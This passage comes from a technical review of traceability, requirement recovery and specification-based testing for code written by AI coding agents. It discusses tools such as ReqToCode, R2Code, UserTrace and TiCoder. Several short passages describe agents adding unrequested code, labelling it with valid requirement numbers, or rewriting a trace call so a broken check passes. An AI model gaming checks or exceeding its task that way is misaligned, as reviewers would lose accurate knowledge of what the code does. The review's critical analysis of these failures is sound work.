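There is some reason to think that false citations of real requirements are the more likely error. Panda also ran the check on 210 programs without planted code, and none cited a requirement that did not exist. The claim of no false alarms is based on this result, but it also means that the two models never made the mistake the check can detect in those programs. They may have added nothing beyond the specification, or they may have added code and labeled it with a real requirement number or none. The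 tests can't distinguish these possibilities, because the planted additions passed the tests too. Tang and colleagues found that coding agents in ordinary use do exceed their instructions, and an agent that has to put a requirement number on every line can easily use a valid one.

Panda's bibliography shows how such an error can pass a check. The paper cites *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* as a source on detecting copied code, and a study of casual contributors to software projects as a survey of traceability tools. Both works exist and are in the reference list, so a check that only matched citation numbers would accept them. A reader has to know what the works are about to see that the links are false.

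### What citations did to the code

The study also measured how much the code varied between attempts. A score of 1 means two programs have identical text.

| Condition | Mean similarity, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mean similarity, GLM-5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered specification, no citations | 0.745 | 0.644 |
| Numbered specification, citations required | 0.535 | 0.510 |
| OpenSpec | 0.487 | 0.480 |
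| Spec Kit | 0.460 | 0.434 |

Requiring citations made the programs less alike with both models. In the GLM study, the effect was largest on easy tasks and was not statistically significant on hard or large ones. Panda attributes the drop in similarity to the many places where a citation could go, since a model might cite a requirement once for a whole block or again on each line. But the citations were comments, and the comparison removed all comments first, so their position alone can't have lowered the score. Having to cite must have changed the code itself, perhaps because the models broke it into different lines or functions to suit the numbering, but the study doesn't establish how.

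How much similarity matters depends on what the team wants from the code. Every program in the study passed its tests, whatever its similarity score. Lower similarity does make it more tedious to compare a regenerated program with the old one, but this is a modest drawback.

The results table gives a detection rate of 100% for each of the three kinds of planted code, which doesn't fit with the overall rates of 86.4% and 88.0%. Panda had also decided in advance that the hypothesis required code with citations to beat Spec Kit on similarity by more than 0.5 standard deviations. The differences were 0.47 and 0.42, but Panda reported the hypothesis as supported.

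Panda recommends mandatory citations for healthcare, finance and safety-critical software. The experiment is too narrow to support that recommendation, but the practice may still be worth adopting. It takes little effort, it makes every claimed link visible where a reviewer is already reading, and an invented number is easy to catch. However, a clean result doesn't mean that the agent added nothing.

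### Making a broken link break the build

Because a citation in a comment is only text, the comments that cite R2 stay in the code if someone deletes R2 from the specification, and the outdated citations go undetected until somebody runs a check. *ReqToCode* (Schlathölter, 2026) proposes having the compiler do this check.

The method uses a tool that reads the requirements from wherever the team keeps them, such as the project tracker Jira, and generates a named constant for each one, which Schlathölter calls a *Traceable*. If the tyre software were in C, the tool would generate constants for R1, R2 and R3. The programmer or agent writes `trace(R1)` inside `check_pressure` and `verifiesRequirement(R1)` inside its test. If the code refers to a requirement that doesn't exist, it won't compile, just as it wouldn't with any other misspelt name.

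Requirements are usually phased out gradually, so the tool removes them in stages. When the team retires R2, the compiler warns at every place that uses the constant, and the team has a grace period to update the code. The tool then deletes the constant, and any code that still refers to R2 stops the build. For any version of the software, the tool can also list the requirements that no function or no test refers to, which would appear as blank cells in a traceability matrix.

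Changes to a requirement's wording are harder to detect. If the team changes the delay in R1 from 10 seconds to 15, the name R1 still exists and everything compiles. The tool therefore compares dates. If somebody edited R1 on 18 February and the function last changed on 29 January, the tool flags the pair for review. It can also flag pairs where the code has changed and the requirement hasn't, but this would produce many false alarms, because most bug fixes change code without changing a requirement.

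The main limitation, which Schlathölter acknowledges, is that the compiler can confirm that code refers to a requirement but not that the code does what the requirement demands. `check_pressure` could refer to R1 and still ignore the 10 seconds. The compiler also doesn't flag code that refers to no requirement. At one point the paper wrongly claims that code without a valid reference "fails to build regardless of its origin", which contradicts its own list of limitations. `upload_readings` is legal C even without a `trace` call, so listing such functions would take a separate search.

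The paper's evidence is one invented example, about sensor readings in a vehicle, and the experience of using the method on Ariadne, the software that implements it. Ariadne traces its own requirements and can generate constants for Java, C and C++. This shows that the tool runs and that its developers find it acceptable. The paper reports no measurements, no outside users and no comparison with a team that keeps a spreadsheet. It also credits Ruiz and colleagues with finding that rapid iteration frequently breaks manual links, but their survey asked about costs, tools and responsibilities and did not measure how often links break.

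The mechanism is still plausible, because compilers reliably reject names that don't exist. It would also suit coding agents in one respect, since an agent acts on compiler errors but may never open a spreadsheet. However, suppose the tool deletes R2 and the build fails. Someone ought to ask whether `clear_warning` should still exist, but an agent told to get the build working can simply change `trace(R2)` to `trace(R1)`, and the compiler will accept it.

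Schlathölter suggests having a language model read each declared link and flag the doubtful ones for a person to check, which is a narrower job than searching finished code for links that nobody recorded. A simpler precaution is to look for changes that alter a `trace` call but leave the code around it untouched. These are easy to find in Git, and a reviewer with little time could start with them.

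## Can missing links be recovered from finished code?

Many teams start to care about traceability only after the code is finished, when the prompts are gone and nobody has linked the requirements to the code. Recording links while the agent wrote the code would have spared them the work of recovering the links later. If the tyre team still has requirements R1 to R3, it can search the code for the functions that implement each one. If it lost the requirements or never wrote any, someone has to read the code and write down what it seems to be for.

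Language models can quickly link existing requirements to code and write new requirements from it, but the links deserve more trust. Anyone who has both R1 and a function can check whether a proposed link between them is right. A newly written requirement can describe the code perfectly and still be something nobody wanted.

### How a model matches requirements to code

The oldest matching programs compare words. Because "pressure" appears in both R1 and `check_pressure`, such a program proposes a link between them. It will miss the code for R3 if the "sensor fault" message is in a function called `handle_timeout`.

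Newer systems add a language model. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *R2Code*, describe one that works in four steps:

1. It splits the program into units such as files, classes or functions, and the model writes a short summary of each.
2. For each requirement, it retrieves a few candidate units. Longer requirements with more conditions get a wider search. It drops candidates whose summaries share too few words with the requirement, and passes on ten at most.
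3. The model breaks the requirement into intent, actions, conditions and outputs, and breaks the code into four corresponding parts. It scores each pair of parts from 0 to 1, once for whether the code satisfies the requirement and once in the opposite direction. R2Code combines the scores into one average.
4. The model writes an explanation of the link and checks that explanation against the requirement. R2Code adjusts the score to match, and keeps the link if the result reaches a set threshold.

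Suppose `check_pressure` still warns immediately, without the 10 seconds that R1 requires. The model might score it 0.9 for intent, actions and outputs but only 0.3 for conditions. The average is 0.75, so the link would pass a threshold of 0.7. That is correct by Wang and colleagues' definition, which counts a link as true if the code implements the requirement "fully or partially". So even a perfect matching tool would find the code meant to satisfy R1 but wouldn't show whether the code satisfies it.

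In the fourth step, the model checks its explanation against the requirement without going back to the code, so errors in the explanation can go unnoticed. If the model wrongly writes that `check_pressure` waits 10 seconds, the explanation matches R1 and passes.

### Counting wrong links and missed links

Suppose a project has 10 true links, and a tool proposes 8 links of which 6 are true. *Precision* is the share of proposed links that are true, here 6/8 or 0.75. *Recall* is the share of true links that the tool found, here 6/10 or 0.60. The *F1 score* combines the two and is low if either is low:

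F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

An F1 of 0.67 can mean that a tool missed four of ten true links and added two wrong ones. In a project with 1,000 true links, a tool misses 1,000 × (1 − recall) of them and adds 1,000 × recall × (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones.

The table applies this to three studies. Wang and colleagues tested R2Code against BM25, a standard keyword ranking method, on five sets of requirements and code, including iTrust, a medical records system. *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* (Alor, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) had three models link passages of documentation to code in two open-source projects, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best F1 on both. *TraceLLM* (Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine, 2026) linked requirements and similar texts to designs, tests and regulations, but not to source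 code.

| Tool and data | What it links | Precision | Recall | Missed per 1,000 true links | Wrong links added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, iTrust | Requirements and code | 0.62 | 0.61 | 392 | 368 |
| R2Code, iTrust | Requirements and code | 0.76 | 0.71 | 295 | 228 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Crawl4AI | Documentation and code | 0.95 | 0.68 | 320 | 34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Unity Catalog | Documentation and code | 0.87 | 0.75 | 252 | 112 |
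| TraceLLM, CM1 (aerospace) | Requirements and designs | 0.40 | 0.82 | 180 | 1,230 |
| TraceLLM, EasyClinic | Use cases and tests | 0.58 | 0.93 | 70 | 673 |
| TraceLLM, EasyClinic | Use cases and interaction diagrams | 0.89 | 0.80 | 200 | 99 |
| TraceLLM, CCHIT (healthcare) | Requirements and regulations | 0.41 | 0.84 | 160 | 1,209 |

R2Code clearly beats keyword ranking, but it still misses almost three links in ten. Its F1 ranged from 0.71 to 0.76 across the five datasets. On iTrust, the self-check in its fourth step mainly let more links through, although Wang and colleagues introduce it to reduce false links. Without the self-check, precision rose to 0.79 and recall fell to 0.61.

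The paper's results for R2Code on iTrust are also inconsistent. In the cost table, R2Code finds all 1,156 true links, but with a recall of 0.705 it would have found only about 815.

Alor and colleagues' figures are more trustworthy in one way, because they chose projects created after the models' training data ended. The models could not have memorised the answers, as they might have with an old public dataset like iTrust. But the task was easier, because the models chose among only 29 code elements in one project and 76 in the other, and the researchers had removed every passage that matched no code. The test therefore didn't measure how well the models find forgotten requirements, which is one of the main reasons to trace code.

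Names strongly affected which links Claude recovered. In Crawl4AI, the documentation explicitly named the code element for 45% of the links Claude found and 9% of those it missed. Claude also made mistakes based on names, such as assuming that `CosineStrategy` was a kind of `ChunkingStrategy` although nothing in the code connected the two.

A single word in the prompt can change the balance between missed and wrong links. Alturayeif and colleagues first asked GPT-4o mini whether a design element "fulfils" a requirement, then whether it "directly" fulfils it. Precision rose from 0.38 to 0.49 and recall stayed at 0.56. A prompt containing the same word led a small Llama model to reject nearly every pair.

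Researchers usually accept more wrong links in order to miss fewer true ones, since a reviewer can reject a wrong link but won't see one that the tool never proposed. Alturayeif and colleagues therefore judge their tool by F2, a version of F1 that gives recall more weight. The tool scored between 0.68 and 0.83. This trade-off suits a team trying to find all the code that a change to R1 might affect.

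It makes less sense for a team looking for code that nobody asked for. If a tool misses the true link between `clear_warning` and R2, the function appears to have no purpose, and someone spends a few minutes investigating. If the tool wrongly links `upload_readings` to R1, the upload looks as if someone requested it. With 1,230 wrong links for every 1,000 true ones, a good deal of unrequested code could go unnoticed unless someone reviewed every proposed link.

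### Scores that look better than they are

TVR, a tool for automotive requirements, has a reported accuracy of 98.87% in judging whether links between requirements are valid. These links don't involve code, and the figure doesn't measure how many missing links the tool would find.

Accuracy is also a poor measure for a search through a whole project, because almost every possible pair of a requirement and a code unit is unrelated. Wang and colleagues' version of iTrust has 335 requirements and 1,818 code units, which make 609,030 pairs. Only 1,156 of these are true links, so a tool that proposed no links would be 99.8% accurate.

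A similar problem affects tests with equal numbers of true and false pairs. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used such tests in *Synergistic Enhancement of Requirement-to-Code Traceability*. They had language models write extra training examples for a smaller matching model, which raised its average F1 on eTour, a tourism guide, from 59% to 84%. The improvement is impressive, but the score would not hold in a search of the whole project. Suppose a tool recognises 80% of true pairs and wrongly accepts 10% of false ones. Its precision on a balanced test is 0.89. On the full eTour data, with 308 true pairs and 6,420 false ones, it would propose about 246 true links and 642 wrong ones, for a precision of 0.28.

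Even scores on datasets with the same name may not be comparable. iTrust has 1,156 true links in Wang and colleagues' study and 402 in Zhang and colleagues', and the two versions of eTour differ by more.

All these systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier. Today's models would probably do better, but how much better is hard to predict, because some of the errors come from requirements and code that give a model little information.

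### Badly worded requirements

Even when a team has kept its requirements, they may be badly written. Vogelsang, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Requirements Smells in Prompts*, tested how much this matters on five small Java games with 94 requirements, of which the code implemented 70. They wrote flawed versions of 72 requirements, with problems such as vague words, unclear pronouns and contradictions. They then asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 whether the code implemented each requirement and, if so, in which lines.

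When requirements were well written, the models correctly judged whether the code implemented them about 95% of the time. Unlike Alor and colleagues' test, this one included requirements with no matching code, so the result is encouraging evidence that models can spot unimplemented requirements in a small program. Finding the exact lines was harder, with average F1 scores of 0.68 and 0.60.

Bad wording had only a modest effect. Accuracy on the yes-or-no question fell by about one percentage point for every additional 10% of requirements with a flaw, and the effect on finding the lines was not statistically significant. Contradictions and ambiguities were generally the worst flaws. GPT-4o's accuracy was 83% on requirements with those problems, compared with 98% on requirements with grammatical faults, such as an unclear "it".

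The programs averaged about 160 lines, so the effect could be larger in a real product. The human reviewers who prepared the correct answers also agreed less often about the flawed requirements. If people can't agree on whether the code implements "warn the driver when a tyre is low", a confident answer from a model only hides the disagreement.

### Reading the links from the model itself

Matching tools examine the code after the model has written it. In *Code Gradients* (2024), North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo tried to find the links inside the model while it was writing the code.

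Their method uses *gradients*, which measure how much the model's output would change if a piece of its input changed slightly. The researchers split a prompt into separate requirements and had the model write the code. They calculated how much each word or word fragment in the prompt influenced each piece of the output, and kept the largest value for each word or fragment. They combined these values into one score per requirement. They suspected the model of ignoring the requirement with the lowest score, so they asked it to rewrite the code with closer attention to that requirement.

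In their example, the prompt asked for a function that generates a six-character string with at least one number and a repeated character. CodeLlama, an open model from Meta, wrote code that didn't guarantee a number. That requirement had the lowest score, so the researchers could find the error without running or reading the code. When they pointed out the requirement, the model corrected the code.

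The idea is ingenious, but a requirement can influence code that doesn't satisfy it. For example, the words "10 seconds" in R1 could strongly influence a model that then writes a delay of 10 minutes. A requirement with the lowest score hasn't necessarily been missed either, because some requirement always scores lowest, even when the code satisfies all of them. The calculation also needs access to the model's internal workings, which companies selling closed models generally don't give their customers. A team with finished code could repeat the calculation only if it still had both the prompt and the model.

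North and colleagues presented the work as a first step that needed further validation. Vogelsang and colleagues cite it, as do Wang and colleagues, but both groups instead prompted a model to judge the finished code. That approach works with any model and any code, including code written by people, but it doesn't try to observe what the original model responded to.

### Writing requirements from the code

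When no requirements survive, a model can draft some from the code. A plain description of a function is easy to get but not much use to the person who wanted the software. *UserTrace* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "verifies a user's password hash against the stored hash" with what the user would say, that people can log in securely. The system aims for the second kind of statement and links each one to the code that implements it.

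UserTrace first maps how the parts of a program depend on each other. One agent describes each part, starting with those that depend on nothing else, so that it can use the earlier descriptions for the more complicated parts. The system then groups related files, and a second agent turns each group's descriptions into a user-level requirement. A third agent searches the internet for business knowledge, such as the field's usual terms and rules. A fourth compares the draft requirement with the code and sends it back if it lacks detail or business context.

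Jin and colleagues tested the system on three older projects whose original requirements survive. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the recovered requirements matched the originals with an F1 of 0.89 for a tourism guide and 0.91 for a school monitoring system, but only 0.41 for a local government system. GPT-4o's best score on the three projects was 0.54.

The links were much worse. The best F1 on any project was 0.36, even though Jin and colleagues counted a requirement's links as correct if they overlapped sufficiently with those of an original requirement. They call the links "live" because they are supposed to keep up with changes to the code, but the experiments used fixed versions of each project.

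The good scores for the requirements show only that a model can often reconstruct what people wanted from code that does roughly what they wanted. A team checking model-written code needs to find the places where the code differs from what people wanted, and the experiment included no planted differences of this kind.

### How a bug becomes a requirement

Suppose the tyre team has only the first version of its code, which treats a dead sensor as a pressure of zero and triggers the low-pressure warning. A model asked to recover the requirements would write "warn when the sensor reads zero". This describes the code accurately, but it makes the bug a requirement. Any test written from that requirement will pass, and a reviewer will find that the code matches it.

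Checking whether code does what people intended is circular when the only evidence of their intention is the code itself. Comparing a description with the code it was derived from can reveal errors in the description, but not mistakes in the code that the description accurately repeats. UserTrace's fourth agent has this limit because it checks each draft against the code it came from.

Searching for business knowledge could make things worse. Given `upload_readings`, an agent might learn that haulage companies monitor tyre pressure remotely and write "the system shall report tyre pressure to support fleet maintenance". That would be a sensible reason for the upload, but nobody on the team ever had it. The blank cell in the traceability matrix would then contain a requirement with a stated purpose, making the upload look better justified than the warning.

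Recovered requirements are still useful for questions that aren't about intent. A developer who has to change unfamiliar code benefits from an accurate description of what it does now, including its bugs. A team rewriting the software in another language without changing its behaviour needs the same description. Labelling that description "requirements" causes problems, though, because readers can mistake the bugs for intended behaviour.

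### Can a person confirm or reject each statement?

A model can draft requirements from the code and leave a person to decide whether they are right. Someone who knows cars, for example, might reject "warn when the sensor reads zero" because a dead sensor also reads zero. That objection comes from outside the code, so the code is no longer checked only against a description of itself. This also lets people who can't read code take part.

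Jin and colleagues have a little evidence that UserTrace works. Three experienced developers each described software they wanted, and Amazon's Kiro generated it. The developers then judged whether the result matched their intentions. They were right 63% of the time without UserTrace. With the requirements it recovered, they were right 85% of the time and took about a third less time.

Three people are too few to establish the size of the effect, and each of them judged the same project both ways, so some of the gain may come from familiarity. They had also just written down what they wanted, whereas a team that has lost its prompts and requirements may have nobody who remembers what the code was meant to do. The participants' confidence rose from 3.3 to 4.7 out of 5, although they still misjudged about one statement in seven.

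Whether people approve a statement depends heavily on how the model words it. "Warn when the sensor reads zero" is easy to approve, since a tyre with no pressure is flat. "When the sensor sends nothing, tell the driver that the tyre is low" describes the same behaviour but is much easier to reject. At the user level, the statement might become "the system shall warn drivers about low tyre pressure". Everyone would confirm this, but it omits the dead sensor, the missing delay and the choice of 192 kPa. A more abstract requirement is easier to read but leaves out the details where the mistakes are. Some testing methods avoid part of this problem by showing people a specific case and asking what should happen.

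Reviewers also can't spot an omission just by checking each statement on the list. The first version of the code had no "sensor fault" message, so no recovered requirement would mention one. To notice that R3 is missing, a reviewer has to think about sensor failures independently, and a tidy list of statements to approve doesn't encourage that.

A better check is to compare the recovered text with something people wrote for another purpose, such as bug reports, manuals or old discussions. Models can help find such material. In *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering*, Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 search 80,642 messages in the chat archives of the Rust programming language project for those related to nine of its goals. People then checked the five best matches each model returned. Depending on the model and the prompt, 53% to 73% of the matches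 were valid for the broad goals, and 62% to 91% for the more specific task descriptions. Nobody knows how many relevant messages the models missed, because no complete list exists.

The models' explanations of the matches scored about 4 out of 5 for correctness, but Dąbrowski and colleagues advise treating them as supporting evidence, not as an authoritative account of why people made a decision. The original message is better evidence. If an engineer once complained in the team chat that a dead sensor looked like a flat tyre, that message is a good reason to reject the recovered requirement "warn when the sensor reads zero". If the only discussion was in a deleted prompt, there may be nothing to find, and whoever approves the requirement is making a new decision. The record should include that person's name and the approval date, so that nobody later mistakes the decision for what the team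 originally wanted.

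## Can tests written from a specification show that the code does what was meant?

Once somebody has agreed to R1, R2 and R3, a tester can work out from them what the tyre software should do without opening the code. *Specification-based testing* means deriving tests from requirements. The tester takes each test's input and expected result from the requirement, so a mistake in the code can't influence either. The tests still can't show whether 192 kPa is a safe threshold.

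### Choosing inputs for R1

Testers can't try every possible sequence of pressure readings, so they group the inputs that the requirement treats alike into classes and test one or two from each. R1 has three classes of reading: valid and below 192 kPa, valid and at or above 192 kPa, and missing or invalid. Code that handles 150 kPa correctly will probably handle 160 kPa too, so a second test in the middle of a class adds little.

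Mistakes are more likely at the edges, where whoever writes the code has to choose between "less than" and "less than or equal to". R1 has one edge in pressure and another in time. Every test in the table starts with a properly inflated tyre and no warning showing. The last column shows how the first version of the code behaved, which the agent wrote before the team had any requirements.

| Reading | Held for | R1 requires | First version of the code |
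|---|---|---|---|
| 191 kPa | 9.9 seconds | No warning | Warning |
| 191 kPa | 10.1 seconds | Warning | Warning |
| 192 kPa | 10.1 seconds | No warning | No warning |
| 193 kPa | 10.1 seconds | No warning | No warning |
| No signal | 10.1 seconds | No low-pressure warning | Warning |

The first version fails two of the five tests. It passes the test at 192 kPa, which would catch code that warned at "192 or below". The test at 193 kPa adds less, because any simple threshold that wrongly triggered a warning at 193 would also trigger one at 192. Testers include it to catch odder mistakes, such as a check for "not equal to 192".

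Writing the tests can also reveal gaps in the requirement. Suppose the pressure stays at 191 kPa for six seconds, one reading goes missing, and the pressure then stays at 191 kPa for another six seconds. R1 doesn't specify whether the missing reading restarts the 10-second count. A tester who has to write the expected result will need to ask someone, whereas a model writing the code has probably already implemented one of the two behaviors.

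### Rules that must hold for every input

In *property-based testing*, the tester writes a rule that must hold for all inputs, and a tool generates hundreds or thousands of random inputs to try to find a violation. For R1, one rule could be that whenever the low-pressure warning comes on, every reading in the previous 10 seconds was valid and below 192 kPa. The first version of the code would break this rule at the first low reading. Many tools then shorten the failing input, so the tester sees one low reading instead of two hundred random numbers.

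Software that never showed a warning would also satisfy that rule, so the tester needs a second rule requiring the warning to be on after any 10 seconds of valid readings below 192 kPa.

Random inputs can miss the cases that matter. Suppose the tool draws one reading per second, uniformly at random between 0 and 400 kPa. Each reading has a 48% chance of being below 192, so the chance that ten in a row are below it is 0.48¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,500. Few short sequences would therefore include a point where the warning should come on. The tester has to make the tool hold the pressure steady for a while and favour values near 192, which takes the same understanding of R1 as choosing the inputs by hand. Even then, thousands of successful runs do not amount to a proof, which covers every input.

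### Would the tests catch a fault?

A team with a hundred model-written tests may not have time to read them all, but *mutation testing* can measure how thorough they are. A tool creates many *mutants*, which are copies of the program with one small fault each, and runs the tests on all of them. A mutant is "killed" if at least one test fails. If a mutant survives, the team has found something that its tests don't check. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

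Take the test that the agent wrote for the traceability matrix, which held the pressure at 180 kPa for 15 seconds and expected a warning. Starting from a correct `check_pressure`, a tool might plant five faults:

- change "below 192" to "192 or below"
- raise 192 to 193
- lengthen the delay from 10 seconds to 12
- remove the delay
- reverse the comparison, so the software warns about high pressure

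The agent's test kills only the last mutant, for a score of 20%. The first four tests in the table above kill all five.

The weakness of mutation testing is that it uses the existing code as its standard. Suppose the agent's first version gives a low-pressure warning when a sensor is dead, and the agent has written a test that expects this warning. If a planted fault makes the software ignore dead sensors, that mutant behaves better than the original, but the test fails on it and the tool counts the failure as a success. Tests that require buggy behavior can therefore get a perfect score.

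*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) examines whether mutation scores and coverage (the share of the code that tests run) indicate how effective model-written tests are. It reports a strong correlation but treats buggy code as a separate question, because a model that reads buggy code may write tests that require the buggy behavior.

### Tests written from faulty code

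A coding agent that writes tests has usually just written the code, so the code is still in the conversation. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) measured how much harm this does. Eleven models wrote tests for 318 methods (named pieces of a program), once from a buggy version of the code and once from the fixed version. Both versions came from Defects4J, a public collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects.

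Zhao and colleagues counted a test as *misguided* if it passed on the buggy version and failed on the fixed one. An earlier study counted every test that passed on buggy code, which greatly exaggerates the problem because buggy code still gives the right answer to most inputs. Even by the stricter definition, models that saw the buggy code wrote significantly more misguided tests than models that saw the fixed code, and fewer tests that exposed the bug.

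In one example, a method was meant to compare two pieces of text and return "true" if their contents matched. The buggy version returned "false" when Java stored the same text in two different kinds of object. A model given this code treated "false" as the correct result and wrote a test to check for it.

In the study's remedy, a model first describes what the method is for, without quoting the code. This description then replaces the code in the prompt for writing tests. In the text-comparison example, the resulting test expected "true" and exposed the bug. Adding the description but leaving the buggy code in the prompt helped little. On correct code, the method produced about as many false alarms as the usual approach, so a team can use it without knowing whether there is a bug.

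A description recovered from buggy code can repeat the bug, so this result is better than one might expect. The models often avoided repeating bugs, probably because a method's name and surroundings can reveal what it should do. Anyone who knows Java can guess how a method called `equals` should behave. In the tyre software, a model might guess that a dead sensor is different from a flat tyre, but it couldn't tell from the code whether 192 should have been 180. The bugs in Defects4J have also been public for years, so some models may have seen the fixes during training.

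The other option is to write the tests before the code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, compared the two orders using five models and three sets of Python exercises. The models wrote ten programs for each exercise. The researchers kept programs that ran but gave wrong answers, discarded those whose faults were easy to find, and selected the one with the subtlest fault for each exercise. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written before it. Asking the models to reason step by step made no apparent difference.

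Both figures are low partly because the researchers selected for subtle faults, but tests written from the task description alone still missed three in four. Some tests may not have included an input that would expose the fault. Others may have missed faults because the same model wrote both the program and the tests, and a model that misreads a task once can misread it again, even without seeing its earlier answer.

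Models can nevertheless write useful tests. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), model-written tests detected 69% of 29 real Python bugs, while the projects' human-written tests detected 17.2%. The comparison favours the model, which was given context retrieved for the task, while the human tests were general-purpose. Bugs that existing tests catch also tend to get fixed before they enter a project's history. The result is a good reason to have a model write tests when someone fixes a bug, but it doesn't show that models generally write better tests than people.

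### Different programs, same mistake

To avoid shared mistakes, a team might have a second model write the tests, or have several models write the program and compare the results. Either approach helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

Engineers had the same hope for human programmers. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. This assumes that the versions fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption by having 27 students at two universities separately write a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together significantly more often than independence would predict. A follow-up analysis found that a few kinds of mistake, mostly in geometry,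 accounted for most of the shared failures.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with language models and the original specification, using 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random tests to take part, and 48 passed. On the next million inputs, 27 of those programs never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, whereas independent failures would have produced about 115 such cases. The shared failures occurred across different agents and languages.

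The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a straight line, the first circle is much larger than the second. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits another of their examples, an ambiguity about how to measure an angle, but the circle question has only one right answer, so this error looks more like a mistake in geometry that many models share.

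Majority voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tested all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and found an average of 131 failures per million inputs, compared with 387 for a single program. However, more than half of the individual failures came from one very bad program, which any two sound partners could outvote. There were still 5,452 groups that failed at least once, with an average of about 416 failures each and a maximum of 419. This suggests that nearly all of them failed on the same few hundred inputs, where at least two of the three programs made the same mistake. None of the admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so picking that agent would have worked better than voting, though nobody could have known this beforehand.

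Passing the 200 tests was weak evidence, since 21 of the 48 programs that passed them later failed. A program that fails on only 419 inputs in a million passes 200 random tests with probability (1 − 0.000419)²⁰⁰, or about 92%. A tester who chose three points almost in a line would have had a much better chance of finding the circle mistake.

One missile program is a narrow basis for a general conclusion, but *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems. The programs shared far more failures than they would have by chance. If two programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests, they would share *F*₁ × *F*₂ / *T* failures by chance on average, so two programs that each fail 10 of 100 tests would share one.

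Voting among five programs raised the average share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently, and the share was below 30% when all the programs came from the same model. Contest problems have precise wording and a single correct behaviour, so models would probably share more misreadings of an everyday prompt.

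Both studies compared programs, not tests. But writing a test's expected result, like writing the program, requires working out what the code should do, so a second model that misreads R1 is likely to put the misreading into its tests. Using a different model takes little effort and is worthwhile, though a person should still decide the expected result in important cases.

### Asking the user about disagreements

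People have limited time, so it makes sense to ask them only about cases where the answer matters. TiCoder, which Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, introduced, looks for inputs on which several possible programs disagree:

1. The user asks for a function in ordinary language.
2. A model writes several candidate programs and several tests, each with an input and an expected result.
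3. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate.
4. It selects the test that divides the candidates most evenly. The score is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger, so a 2–3 split scores 0.67 and a 1–4 split scores 0.25. A test on which all the candidates agree scores 0.
5. The user answers yes if the expected result is right, no if it is wrong, or "undefined" if the input makes no sense for this function.
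6. After a yes, TiCoder removes the candidates that fail the test. After a no, it removes those that pass. After "undefined", it removes nothing.
7. It repeats the last three steps up to a set limit, then shows the remaining candidates along with the tests that the user approved.

Suppose a user requests code to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, and three of five candidate programs return 1, 2, 3, 4 while the other two return 1, 3, 4. TiCoder shows the user the output 1, 2, 3, 4 for approval. If the user wanted to remove every copy of a repeated number, they reject it, and TiCoder discards the three programs that returned it. The user didn't have to read any code or notice in advance that the request was ambiguous. The tests a user approves can also be used to check later changes.

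Fakhoury and colleagues tested the idea with 15 people. Each person did three short Python tasks, each with a different assistant. For every task, GPT-3.5 had written four faulty programs, and the researchers added a correct one. The participants had to identify the correct program or report that there was none.

| Assistant | Correct evaluations |
|---|---|
| Shows all five programs | 40% |
| Asks yes-or-no questions about two tests, then shows the remaining programs | 84% |
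| Asks the user to supply the expected results, then shows the remaining programs | 64% |

Participants also reported less mental effort with both versions of TiCoder. The increase from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the increase to 64% was not.

Supplying an answer is harder than judging one, as one task shows. The function had to find the smallest missing number in a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, everyone who was shown the model's answer, 0, accepted it. When participants had to supply the answer themselves, half wrongly wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues note that people might also have accepted 3 if the model had proposed it. TiCoder removes every correct program when a user gives or accepts a wrong answer.

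The conditions were favourable because the researchers had checked beforehand that the tests would eliminate some faulty programs, and the participants had a clear description of what the function should do. Lahiri, who worked on TiCoder, describes the 15 participants as professional developers, but nine of them came from academia.

Fakhoury and colleagues also ran a larger simulation with four models, in which a correct program took the user's place and answered every question perfectly. Within five questions, the share of tasks for which TiCoder's first-choice program was correct rose by about 46 percentage points on average. Real users make mistakes, so this is close to the best that such questions could achieve.

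These results are from 2024, and Lahiri's 2026 article still relies on the same user study. The experiment by Jin and colleagues is more recent but even smaller, with three developers judging software against recovered requirements. Lahiri acknowledges that generating enough alternative programs takes a lot of resources for large pieces of code.

A deeper problem is that TiCoder can only ask the user about behaviour that differs between candidate programs. If all of a model's programs share the same wrong behaviour, as Richter and Papadakis often found with flawed exercises, the user isn't asked about it. For example, if every candidate for the tyre software treats a silent sensor as a flat tyre, the user never gets a question about silent sensors. Generating candidates with several models would help somewhat, but different models can make the same mistakes.

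### Checks on every result

A *postcondition* is a check on a function's result that must hold for any input, whereas a test checks only one input. The two conditions in Lahiri's duplicate-removal example are postconditions. Postconditions are similar to the rules for property-based testing of R1, but a team can also leave a postcondition in the finished product, where it will catch violations as the software runs.

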